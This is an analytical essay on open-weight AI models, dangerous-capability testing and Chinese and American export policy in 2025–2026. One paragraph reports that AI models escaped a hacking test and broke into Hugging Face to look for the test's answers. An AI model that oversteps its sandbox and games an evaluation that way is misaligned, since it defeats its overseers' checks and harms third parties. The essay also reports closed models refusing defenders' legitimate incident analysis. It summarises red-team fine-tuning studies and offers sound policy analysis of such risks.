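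Anthropic and the American company AE Studio have tried a method that keeps dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module learns from it and the general weights learn less or nothing. During training on ordinary text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active, so that the model works well with or without it. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

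The researchers first tested deleting modules on children's stories with 48 topics. Deleting the module for aliens left a model that predicted stories about aliens roughly as badly as one never trained on any. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion word fragments of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out from the start, and it held up about as well when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with further training. A method for removing a subject from an already trained model failed that test.

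The approach also worked better than filtering when data was poorly labelled. When Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, filtering let a lot of sensitive text through as ordinary text, while much of what the modular model learned from such text still ended up in the right module. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deletion removed more of their ability on the sensitive subject relative to an untouched model of the same size, but the bigger models still retained more knowledge of the subject after deletion than smaller ones did.

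K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest of these models, and Anthropic had not used the method in any of its products when the research came out. If the method works at K3's scale, a company could offer the complete model to vetted customers and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. This would let developers keep releasing strong models and give them a defensible reason to charge for the most valuable version. They would have to keep the modules and the sensitive training data private, which fits poorly with the fuller openness that Ai2 practises.

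### How much harm the models could do

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. Other developers had mostly reported how often a finished model refused harmful requests, a measure of little use for a model whose refusals anyone can remove. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of the attacker, which they assumed to be a skilled group that couldn't build such a model from scratch but could afford to train an existing one much further.

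OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data. The data included laboratory instructions with mistakes that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles in which players break into deliberately vulnerable programs.

The resulting version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Wallace and colleagues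 concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI cited this conclusion among its reasons for releasing the model.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI didn't give the other models the same hostile training. On the other hand, OpenAI chose the tests and had a product to release, and most of the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work. I would still call the study the most useful safety test of an open model up to that point, because it measured what an attacker would have. But gpt-oss was a fairly modest model, and OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as high-risk in biology.

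The evidence about hacking changed a great deal within a year. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues thought that the best models still struggled to complete complex attacks. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American closed models averaged 28.5.

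K3 was further behind on a test built on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to exploit the flaws, but it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so in 20 cases on average.

By December an open model had gone well beyond this. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, one of the strongest closed models of June 2026, on three new simulated networks with better security than the earlier one. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level, which makes Moonshot's comparison with DeepSeek's model less reassuring. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

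Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. The one K3 attacked had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its builders had included on purpose, and K3 started from inside the network. One success in ten should therefore not be treated as a forecast of real break-ins. But the same limits apply to closed models, and the ranking of models is probably more reliable than the absolute scores.

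An opponent of restrictions could answer that a model's ability on a test does not show that it causes harm. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that there was little evidence that open models materially raised the risk of catastrophe. It also listed other obstacles to an attacker, such as banks that block payments and laboratory suppliers that control dangerous materials. After K3.1 Pro, the claim that the advantages are negligible is hard to defend for hacking. In biology, the evidence still comes mainly from written tests. It is likely to stay unsatisfactory, because a decisive experiment would require letting untrained people try to make a dangerous virus.

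### Attackers and defenders

An open model becomes available to defenders and attackers of computer systems at the same time. The signatories of the July letter say this favours defenders. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and rehearse their response. They also say that many teams with access to the weights can find more flaws and develop better safeguards, whereas a few closed services are single points of failure that can go wrong in ways outsiders don't see.

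The letter began with 25 signatories on 24 July and had more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Many signatories profit from open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which profits from closed models, replied on 27 July. Both sides have commercial interests, but those interests don't determine who is right.

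Amodei agreed that open models increase competition and give customers more control, and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". But he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might quickly show someone how to turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and supplied Covid-19 vaccines.

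The difference between the two fields comes from how hard it is to fix a weakness after someone finds it. If a model can find a flaw in a web browser, the browser's developer can use the same model to find it first, fix it and send the update to most users within weeks. If a model can find a way to make a virus spread more easily, knowing this early helps much less, because somebody still has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

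Software flaws can also go unfixed for years, as when a hospital runs an old scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates. An attacker who finds a flaw in the scanner can keep exploiting it. Moonshot argues that open models help here because organisations can use them to inspect old systems that receive little attention from anyone else. That is plausible for an organisation with a capable security team, but a small hospital without one faces the same attackers and benefits much less.

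The most striking example in favour of openness came on 21 July, a few days before the letter, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, including an unreleased one, had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. The closed models couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker.

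This shows that safeguards can hinder defenders who can't switch them off, and that closed models can cause a serious incident before anyone has released them. Closed providers could fix much of the first problem by checking who their customers are and giving security teams a version that refuses less. In an emergency, this would be slower than downloading a model, and defenders would need the provider's approval.

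The case is weaker support for publishing frontier models. Hugging Face was attacked by some of the strongest models, one of them not yet public, and still found an ordinary open model useful. Defenders who have access to the victim's computers and know what normal activity looks like don't always need a model as good as the attacker's.

### Staying behind the frontier

Some developers have compromised by publishing good models and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a much stronger closed model. AI Frontiers observed that Meta was moving toward the same approach, delaying its largest open model and citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep future ones private.

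"Behind the frontier" can mean behind the best closed model or behind the best open one. A developer that stays behind the best open model adds hardly any marginal risk, but if every developer did so, open models would stop improving. If developers stay behind the best closed model instead, open models can keep improving, though later than closed ones. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both and accepted a small advance over existing open models. Moonshot defined its aim for K3.1 Pro relative to the frontier of all models, open and closed.

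The delay gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Government testers have estimated its length by finding the closed model that each open model matches:

| Open model | Closed model of similar ability | Compared on | Delay | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | General ability | 6 months | CAISI |
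| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | just under 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | 5 months | AISI |

AISI measured delays of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. By July 2026 the range had fallen to 4 to 7 months, and in December AISI thought it was still broadly the same.

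A steady delay doesn't limit how dangerous open models become. If a closed model gains an ability in June, an open one will probably have it by the end of the year. In spring 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI said in July that it couldn't tell whether open models would match those advances. K3.1 Pro reached the level of an even newer Mythos model within a few months.

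Whether a five-month delay is enough depends on how long the defence takes. If it takes longer than five months, attackers have the ability from the end of the delay until the defence is ready. A browser company that needs one month to correct a flaw would finish before the delay ends, but a hospital that needs 24 months to replace its scanner would be exposed for 19. If preparing for a new pathogen takes 36 months, people would be unprotected for 31, and closing that gap would require keeping open models three years behind. These durations are only illustrative, but they show why the same compromise can be sensible for hacking and nearly worthless for biology.

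The delay is also useful only to defenders who can access the closed models and get help from them, which Hugging Face could not do during a real attack.

The delay depends on whichever company is willing to publish the strongest model, so OpenAI's caution gives defenders no extra time if Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes something better. A cautious developer then has less reason to hold back, since withholding a model that others have already matched protects nobody. Each developer can also truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, even when the combined effect of all the releases is large.

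AI Frontiers objects to the compromise even if it works. If open models always stay behind, everyone who needs the best AI has to rent it from a few companies whose products they can't inspect or adapt, which it calls "digital feudalism". It wants governments to allow open release by default and to restrict a model only when they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk. A five-month delay seems to do little harm to most businesses, which can wait that long for a cheaper model. It does more harm to outside safety researchers, who would always be studying older models, and the harm grows if AI improves faster. On Moonshot's own hacking test, scores rose from 33 percent to 81 percent in three months.

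Amodei and AI Frontiers disagree about much of this, but both are willing to have open and closed models tested before release. Amodei wants the tests to be compulsory for all sufficiently capable models. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a requirement to get an outside evaluation and explain the decision to publish. K3 went through something like this in July 2026. The British and American testers published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights four days later.

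## Chinese laboratories and Beijing's policy on open models, 2025–2026

Moonshot is one of a handful of Chinese companies that have published the strongest open-weight models since early 2025. The companies had business reasons to publish them, and the Chinese government encouraged it. But neither the companies nor the government promised to continue, and in October 2026 two ministries in Beijing proposed rules that would bring such releases under export control.

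### How DeepSeek changed other companies' plans

In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that R1 showed how much people abroad, and probably many officials in Beijing, had underestimated Chinese AI. Chinese start-ups also saw how much attention a free model could bring them when they sought investors and staff.

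Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, kept its main model closed in 2024. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Li Zixuan, Zhipu's director of product, explained why the company changed course. Li said that after R1, Zhipu's leaders realised that a company could become famous by publishing its model and still earn money from paid access and partnerships. It had to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". Li also said that a Chinese company had to be open to get into the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An API lets a customer's programs send questions to a model on the provider's computers.

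The second reason will probably last longer than the first. A company needs to become famous only once, but an American bank that won't send its documents to a Chinese company's computers today is unlikely to do so next year. If the bank has the weights, it can run the model on its own machines. Even so, Li did not describe openness as permanent. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes another passage from the interview, in which Li called it necessary "right now".

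The main releases since R1 show how far other companies followed, and where Alibaba changed its mind:

| Date | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | Published |
| Late 2025 | Qwen 3 Max | Alibaba | Kept closed |
| First half of 2026 | Qwen 3.6, strongest version | Alibaba | Kept closed |
| Spring 2026 | V4 | DeepSeek | Published |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | Published |
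| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Published, with special terms for large hosts |
| July 2026 (preview) | Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | Published, with a revenue share sought from hosts |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | Published after a staged release |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Published |

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model anyone had released, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) put it fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Uren put it third on the same index, presumably because he counted GPT-5.6 once. K3 came first in a blind comparison of code for web pages, but Moonshot said it still trailed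 the most powerful closed models. American officials accused the company of distilling American models on a large scale.

Anyone can download and modify K3, but large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, so K3 is not open source in the Open Source Initiative's sense. The invented company Larch lost nearly all its income when other hosts could sell its model at cost. Moonshot's licence partly solves this problem, because a large host that competes with Moonshot now has to pay it or break the licence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access had tripled by early September.

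### What the companies gain

Publishing a model can bring a company fame and foreign customers, and it also helps a company that is short of chips. According to Lawfare, nearly every AI researcher its contributors met in China complained of having too little advanced computing power to train and run models. A company that keeps its model closed must run it for every customer on its own chips, and it can't use those chips to train the next model at the same time.

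Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them to serve customers, which leaves 4,000 for training. It then publishes its model's weights, and other companies answer two-thirds of the customers' questions on their own chips. The laboratory now needs only 2,000 chips for customers and can train on 8,000. It loses the income from the questions that others answer, unless those companies pay it a share of their revenue. In that case it earns money from chips that it doesn't own and, under American export controls, may not be able to buy.

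BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, also links openness to scarcity. Chinese developers had fewer chips and less access to finance than American ones, so they focused on making their models efficient and on gaining users, which many tried to do by keeping their models open.

### What the state gains

The day after K3's announcement, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let a company publish such a capable model. Cheung and Wang think the policy is deliberate and that the shortage of computing power is one of the main reasons for it, although a government that censors the internet might be expected to dislike software it can't recall.

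They cite remarks to investors in May 2026 by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. They also note that the four largest American technology companies together invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion. That is a gap of about nine to one in spending, compared with twenty to one in computing power if Liang is right. Weaker Chinese chips probably explain part of the difference, since Liang also said that it takes four of Huawei's chips to match one of Nvidia's.

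Liang was speaking to potential funders, and 5 percent is a suspiciously round number. The gap between the models is also much smaller than two years, since Lawfare's summary of the British and American tests puts K3 about six months behind the American frontier. But the spending figures are consistent with Liang's estimate. China has too few chips to serve the whole world from its own data centres, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that publishing weights moves the cost of running the models to the countries that use them.

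Beijing also wants China's own chips to replace Nvidia's. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to run models on its chips. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model that people already use. Sharma gives two examples. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unfamiliar number format, which it said was for "the next generation of domestically produced chips". Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's V4 running on the day it came out the following spring. Sharma adds that moving such a model to American chips still takes only days, so nothing yet ties users to Chinese chips as CUDA ties them to Nvidia's.

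A third aim is influence in developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its stated purposes include open-source collaboration and wider access to AI. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up to lend to poorer countries before others offered an alternative. Loans take years to negotiate, but Chinese open models had been widely downloaded before WAICO existed. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, had already built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

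Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, says openly that countries that adopt China's open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany them. He thinks this will persuade them better than exporting the rules alone. Sharma describes something similar in hardware. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Washington also helped China's case in June 2026, when it briefly made Anthropic cut foreigners off from its newest models. Countries that run open models on their own computers don't risk losing access in this way.

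The Chinese state also wants to use the models itself. Ministries, banks and the armed forces handle secrets that they won't send to a foreign company. Zhang and a co-author argue that these institutions need the weights, because even a closed Chinese model leaves them dependent on a provider that could stop the service.

This last argument explains why openness is important to Beijing, but it doesn't require publication. DeepSeek could share its weights privately with a ministry, or with Chinese chipmakers under contract. Only two of the state's aims, foreign influence and the use of foreigners' chips, need weights that people abroad can download. If Beijing came to value those aims less, or to fear publication more, it could stop the releases and still keep most of the benefits at home.

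### Companies that have reasons to close

Benefiting from cheap AI evidently isn't enough to make a company publish its models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed, although it earns its money largely from advertising, as Meta does, and by Zuckerberg's reasoning should benefit from free models. But ByteDance already has an enormous audience for its own apps, and it needs a reputation among programmers less than Zhipu did in 2024.

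Alibaba published most of its Qwen models, but from late 2025 it sold its strongest ones, called Max, only as a service. According to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite, its technical staff argued in January 2026 for publishing everything, while managers gave more weight to revenue from paid access. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba then also kept the best version of Qwen 3.6 closed.

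Both sides had a case, because Alibaba sells access to models and also rents out computers. A free Qwen attracts programmers who may later become customers of Alibaba Cloud, where AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. But other cloud providers can run a free Qwen too. Webster thinks Alibaba closed its best model for commercial reasons, since unlike the start-ups it has enough infrastructure to serve users itself.

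On 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot announced K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, and said it would publish them. Ferrari notes that Xi Jinping, China's president, had praised open source in a speech days earlier. Competition with Moonshot seems a likelier reason for Alibaba's decision than a wish to please Beijing, though the timing fits both. Alibaba followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue, which it would not have needed to do if it were only trying to please Beijing. If Alibaba's best model is open because Moonshot's is, Alibaba could reverse the decision as quickly as it made it.

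Investors may push in the other direction. Zhipu has raised billions of dollars by selling shares. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports that DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, apparently ahead of a stock-market listing. These laboratories could follow OpenAI, where each new model became something the company could sell once its investors expected a return.

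So far this hasn't happened in China, at least not visibly. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 after its share sale. MiniMax, which makes the open model M3, told the Hong Kong stock exchange in October that it had completed a government registration for publishing some of its models and licensing them abroad. A company would be unlikely to announce this to shareholders who regarded free models as a waste of money. But these companies are still growing quickly, which usually makes shareholders more patient.

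### Speeches, scholars and meetings

Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers took the speech as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster thinks they overlooked its calls for control. The first of Xi's four views on AI was about openness, but the second called for security and "controllability", and at the end he asked for better measures against loss of control. His phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 national plan, before modern language models existed.

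Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to do it. In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file a record with a regulator and publish as they liked.
- Developers of strategic or frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment before publishing.
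- Technology at the core of national security would normally stay closed, or its developers could open it only within a strictly controlled circle.

The scheme has no legal force, even though Chen presented it at a court's event. Neither does a stricter proposal by the scholar Huang Li for a list of models that nobody may publish, including any that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. But by late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to a national audience.

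An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that restrictions would achieve little. The engineer argued that few people have the computers to run the largest models at a scale that could threaten China, and that the United States, which has them, already has better models of its own. This argument is reasonable for states, but it leaves out criminal groups, which can rent the chips they need.

The Commerce Ministry began leading talks with Chinese AI companies in June, with the state planning agency also taking part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Reuters reported in July that the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether open or closed. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials considered making the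 theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) noted that the limits might cover only future models and that officials might never adopt them.

TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder to win users abroad.

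### The October draft

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft. They proposed to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the text item by item. A large model would need a licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

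- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on the main public tests at the time of export.

K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max both exceed the limit of 2 trillion weights, but the draft would not affect them because the ministries exempt technology that is already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence. Stan reports that any model trained on what the state classes as "important data" would also need one, whatever its size. Other small models with modest training runs would need a licence only while they were among the ten best, so a developer could avoid the requirement by waiting until newer models had pushed its own out of the top ten. The ranking condition applies to models near the frontier, which determine whether open models keep up with closed ones.

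New open releases require a licence, but the Commerce Ministry lists them among the cases for automatic licensing, a simplified procedure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry said companies could still export most AI technologies freely.

The ministries would ban some exports outright, mostly based on a system's training data or purpose. The ban would cover large models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive class of information, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. It would also cover technology for generating malicious code, while technology for finding software flaws would need a licence, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A general model such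 as K3.1 Pro can do a good deal of both, so the ministries will have to decide how to classify it.

A researcher quoted in the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) calls this a tiered system. It resembles Chen's but is more lenient about publishing frontier models. Chen wanted a security assessment before each such release, while the ministries offer a simplified licence.

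The draft is even more lenient towards closed models. A company needs a licence to publish a restricted model's weights, but not to sell foreigners access to the same model through an API, a website or an app, however capable the model is. This gives an undecided developer, as Alibaba was in January, a small reason to stay closed. The reason would become a large one if the ministry made licences slow or uncertain.

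Foreign customers could then still use the best Chinese models, but only in the form that Li said Americans don't accept. Beijing would be protecting its technology but undermining the trust that Zhipu wanted to gain by publishing.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list. Six days later Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Registration is not a licence, as Token Runner points out, although that wording suggests permission. Registration does give the ministry advance notice of each release.

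Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed by early December. The registration duty is therefore the only new restriction on publishing weights known to be in force. The licences and bans are an official proposal, officials have discussed the change to the National Security Law, and Chen's tiers and Huang's list come from scholars. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* summed up the October announcement as "not the end of open weight".

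### What depends on Beijing

The availability of Chinese models already released hardly depends on Beijing, since millions of copies are outside the country and the ministries have exempted whatever is already public. New open models would also keep coming if China stopped releasing them, because Meta, Mistral, Ai2 and others still do.

How close open models are to the frontier depends on China much more. Ferrari observes that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have consistently come from Chinese laboratories. The best Western open-weight model in July 2026, Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, trailed the leading Chinese models. Thinking Machines had also used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in some of Inkling's training. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, some Western open models would also get worse, or at least improve more slowly.

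Open models have stayed near the frontier partly because other developers took over when one closed its models. Alibaba's retreat in late 2025 did little damage because DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot kept publishing open models. This protection depends on the companies deciding separately, so it fails if one government decides for all four.

Beijing could make open models lag further behind closed ones without banning them. K3.1 Pro came out about five months after a closed model of similar hacking ability. If the ministry took six months to issue each licence, the next such model would come out about eleven months behind, assuming its developer worked at the same pace.

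Webster expects officials to step in only if they see a security risk that they can't reduce in other ways and that outweighs the economic and diplomatic benefits. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead them to do so, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people. A cyberattack on China using a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen, seems more likely to persuade them. Even then, Beijing might prefer to make developers filter their training data. Officials may also think they have time, since new dangers should appear first in the most capable American models.

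In August Webster asked whether Beijing would accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, while the registration duty was in force, and it matched Mythos 5 in the British tests. Beijing has therefore allowed the release of at least one such model, but this is only weak evidence of tolerance, because the testers reported their result after the release and Moonshot had said it was reducing the model's hacking skills. Uren predicted in July that the "golden age" of capable open models was ending, but the releases since then have not supported his prediction.

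Sharma argues that countries which build on Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. But she describes this dependence as shallow, because a ministry that uses Qwen can still switch to an American model within months. If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, many users abroad would probably leave, and China would lose the influence it had hoped to gain. Beijing therefore also has a good reason to let the releases continue while customers can easily switch. That reason weakens as foreign engineers, software and chips become more closely tied to Chinese models, because customers who can't leave will accept worse terms.

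## United States policy on open models, 2024–2026

American officials mostly favoured open-weight models in 2024 and 2025, though their reasons changed. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to study these models. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, reported that it had found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out restrictions permanently. It therefore recommended that the government gather evidence, decide in advance what would count as a serious risk, and be ready to act.

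The NTIA reasoned from marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had, and its conclusion depended on the models available at the time. Llama 3.1 had come out a week before the NTIA's report, and no open model could then do what Kimi K3.1 Pro did in the British hacking tests of 2026. Someone who accepted the report's reasoning in 2024 could therefore favour restrictions two years later without contradicting themselves.

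### California's bill and the AI Action Plan

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that might have made the largest models hard to publish. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and modified versions of it from causing mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Covering modified versions would have been difficult for open developers, who can't stop other people from removing a model's safeguards. An early draft also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but legislators later limited this duty to copies under the developer's control.

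Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it singled out expensive models, although small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where a system was used. The veto relieved open developers, but Newsom did not endorse open weights, and his argument would also allow rules for small open models. The bill would have had little immediate effect, since the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under the limit.

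President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was much more favourable to open models. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes it as a roadmap for winning the "AI race". The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. It argued that open models free start-ups from dependence on a closed provider and suit organisations whose data is too sensitive to send to one.

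The plan also said that open models could become global standards and that the leading ones should therefore rest on American values. An official who believes this has a reason to support Meta's releases and to worry about DeepSeek's. When Chinese companies took the lead in open models, the same argument supported action against those companies.

### Early attempts to restrict Chinese models

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. The export ban could have affected any American who published weights that people in China could download. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy research group, later said the measures officials discussed in July 2026 echoed the bill.

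Representative Michael McCaul's ENFORCE Act covered only exports. WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee* reports that a House committee approved it 43 to 3 in 2024. McCaul said the Commerce Department's export office "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He promised the bill would let the office control closed systems without affecting open-source models. Congress did not pass the bill before the congressional term ended in January 2025.

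Officials also tried to act without Congress. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, describes several attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models and considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to deal with them. Security agencies considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

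Other officials, who feared that regulation would slow innovation, stopped all of these plans. Some of these officials, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the summer of 2026. The 2025 policy was therefore less settled than the Action Plan suggested and depended partly on who worked in the White House.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump postponed an order on the review of advanced models, which he had planned to sign on 21 May 2026, because he disliked "certain aspects". The postponement followed calls from technology executives and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review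 of AI Models*.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model.

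The order does not treat open models separately. Lambert quotes a press account of a 9 June meeting at which Reflection AI, an American start-up that planned to publish its models, asked the government to exempt open models according to their capabilities. The length of the review mattered a good deal to such companies. If open models reach a given ability five months after closed ones, a 30-day review would extend the lag to about six months, and the 90-day review in the draft would have extended it to about eight.

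### The June 12 directive

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to require a licence anyway, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. In a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the department told Anthropic that it needed permission before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

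Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm on a Friday and switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models.

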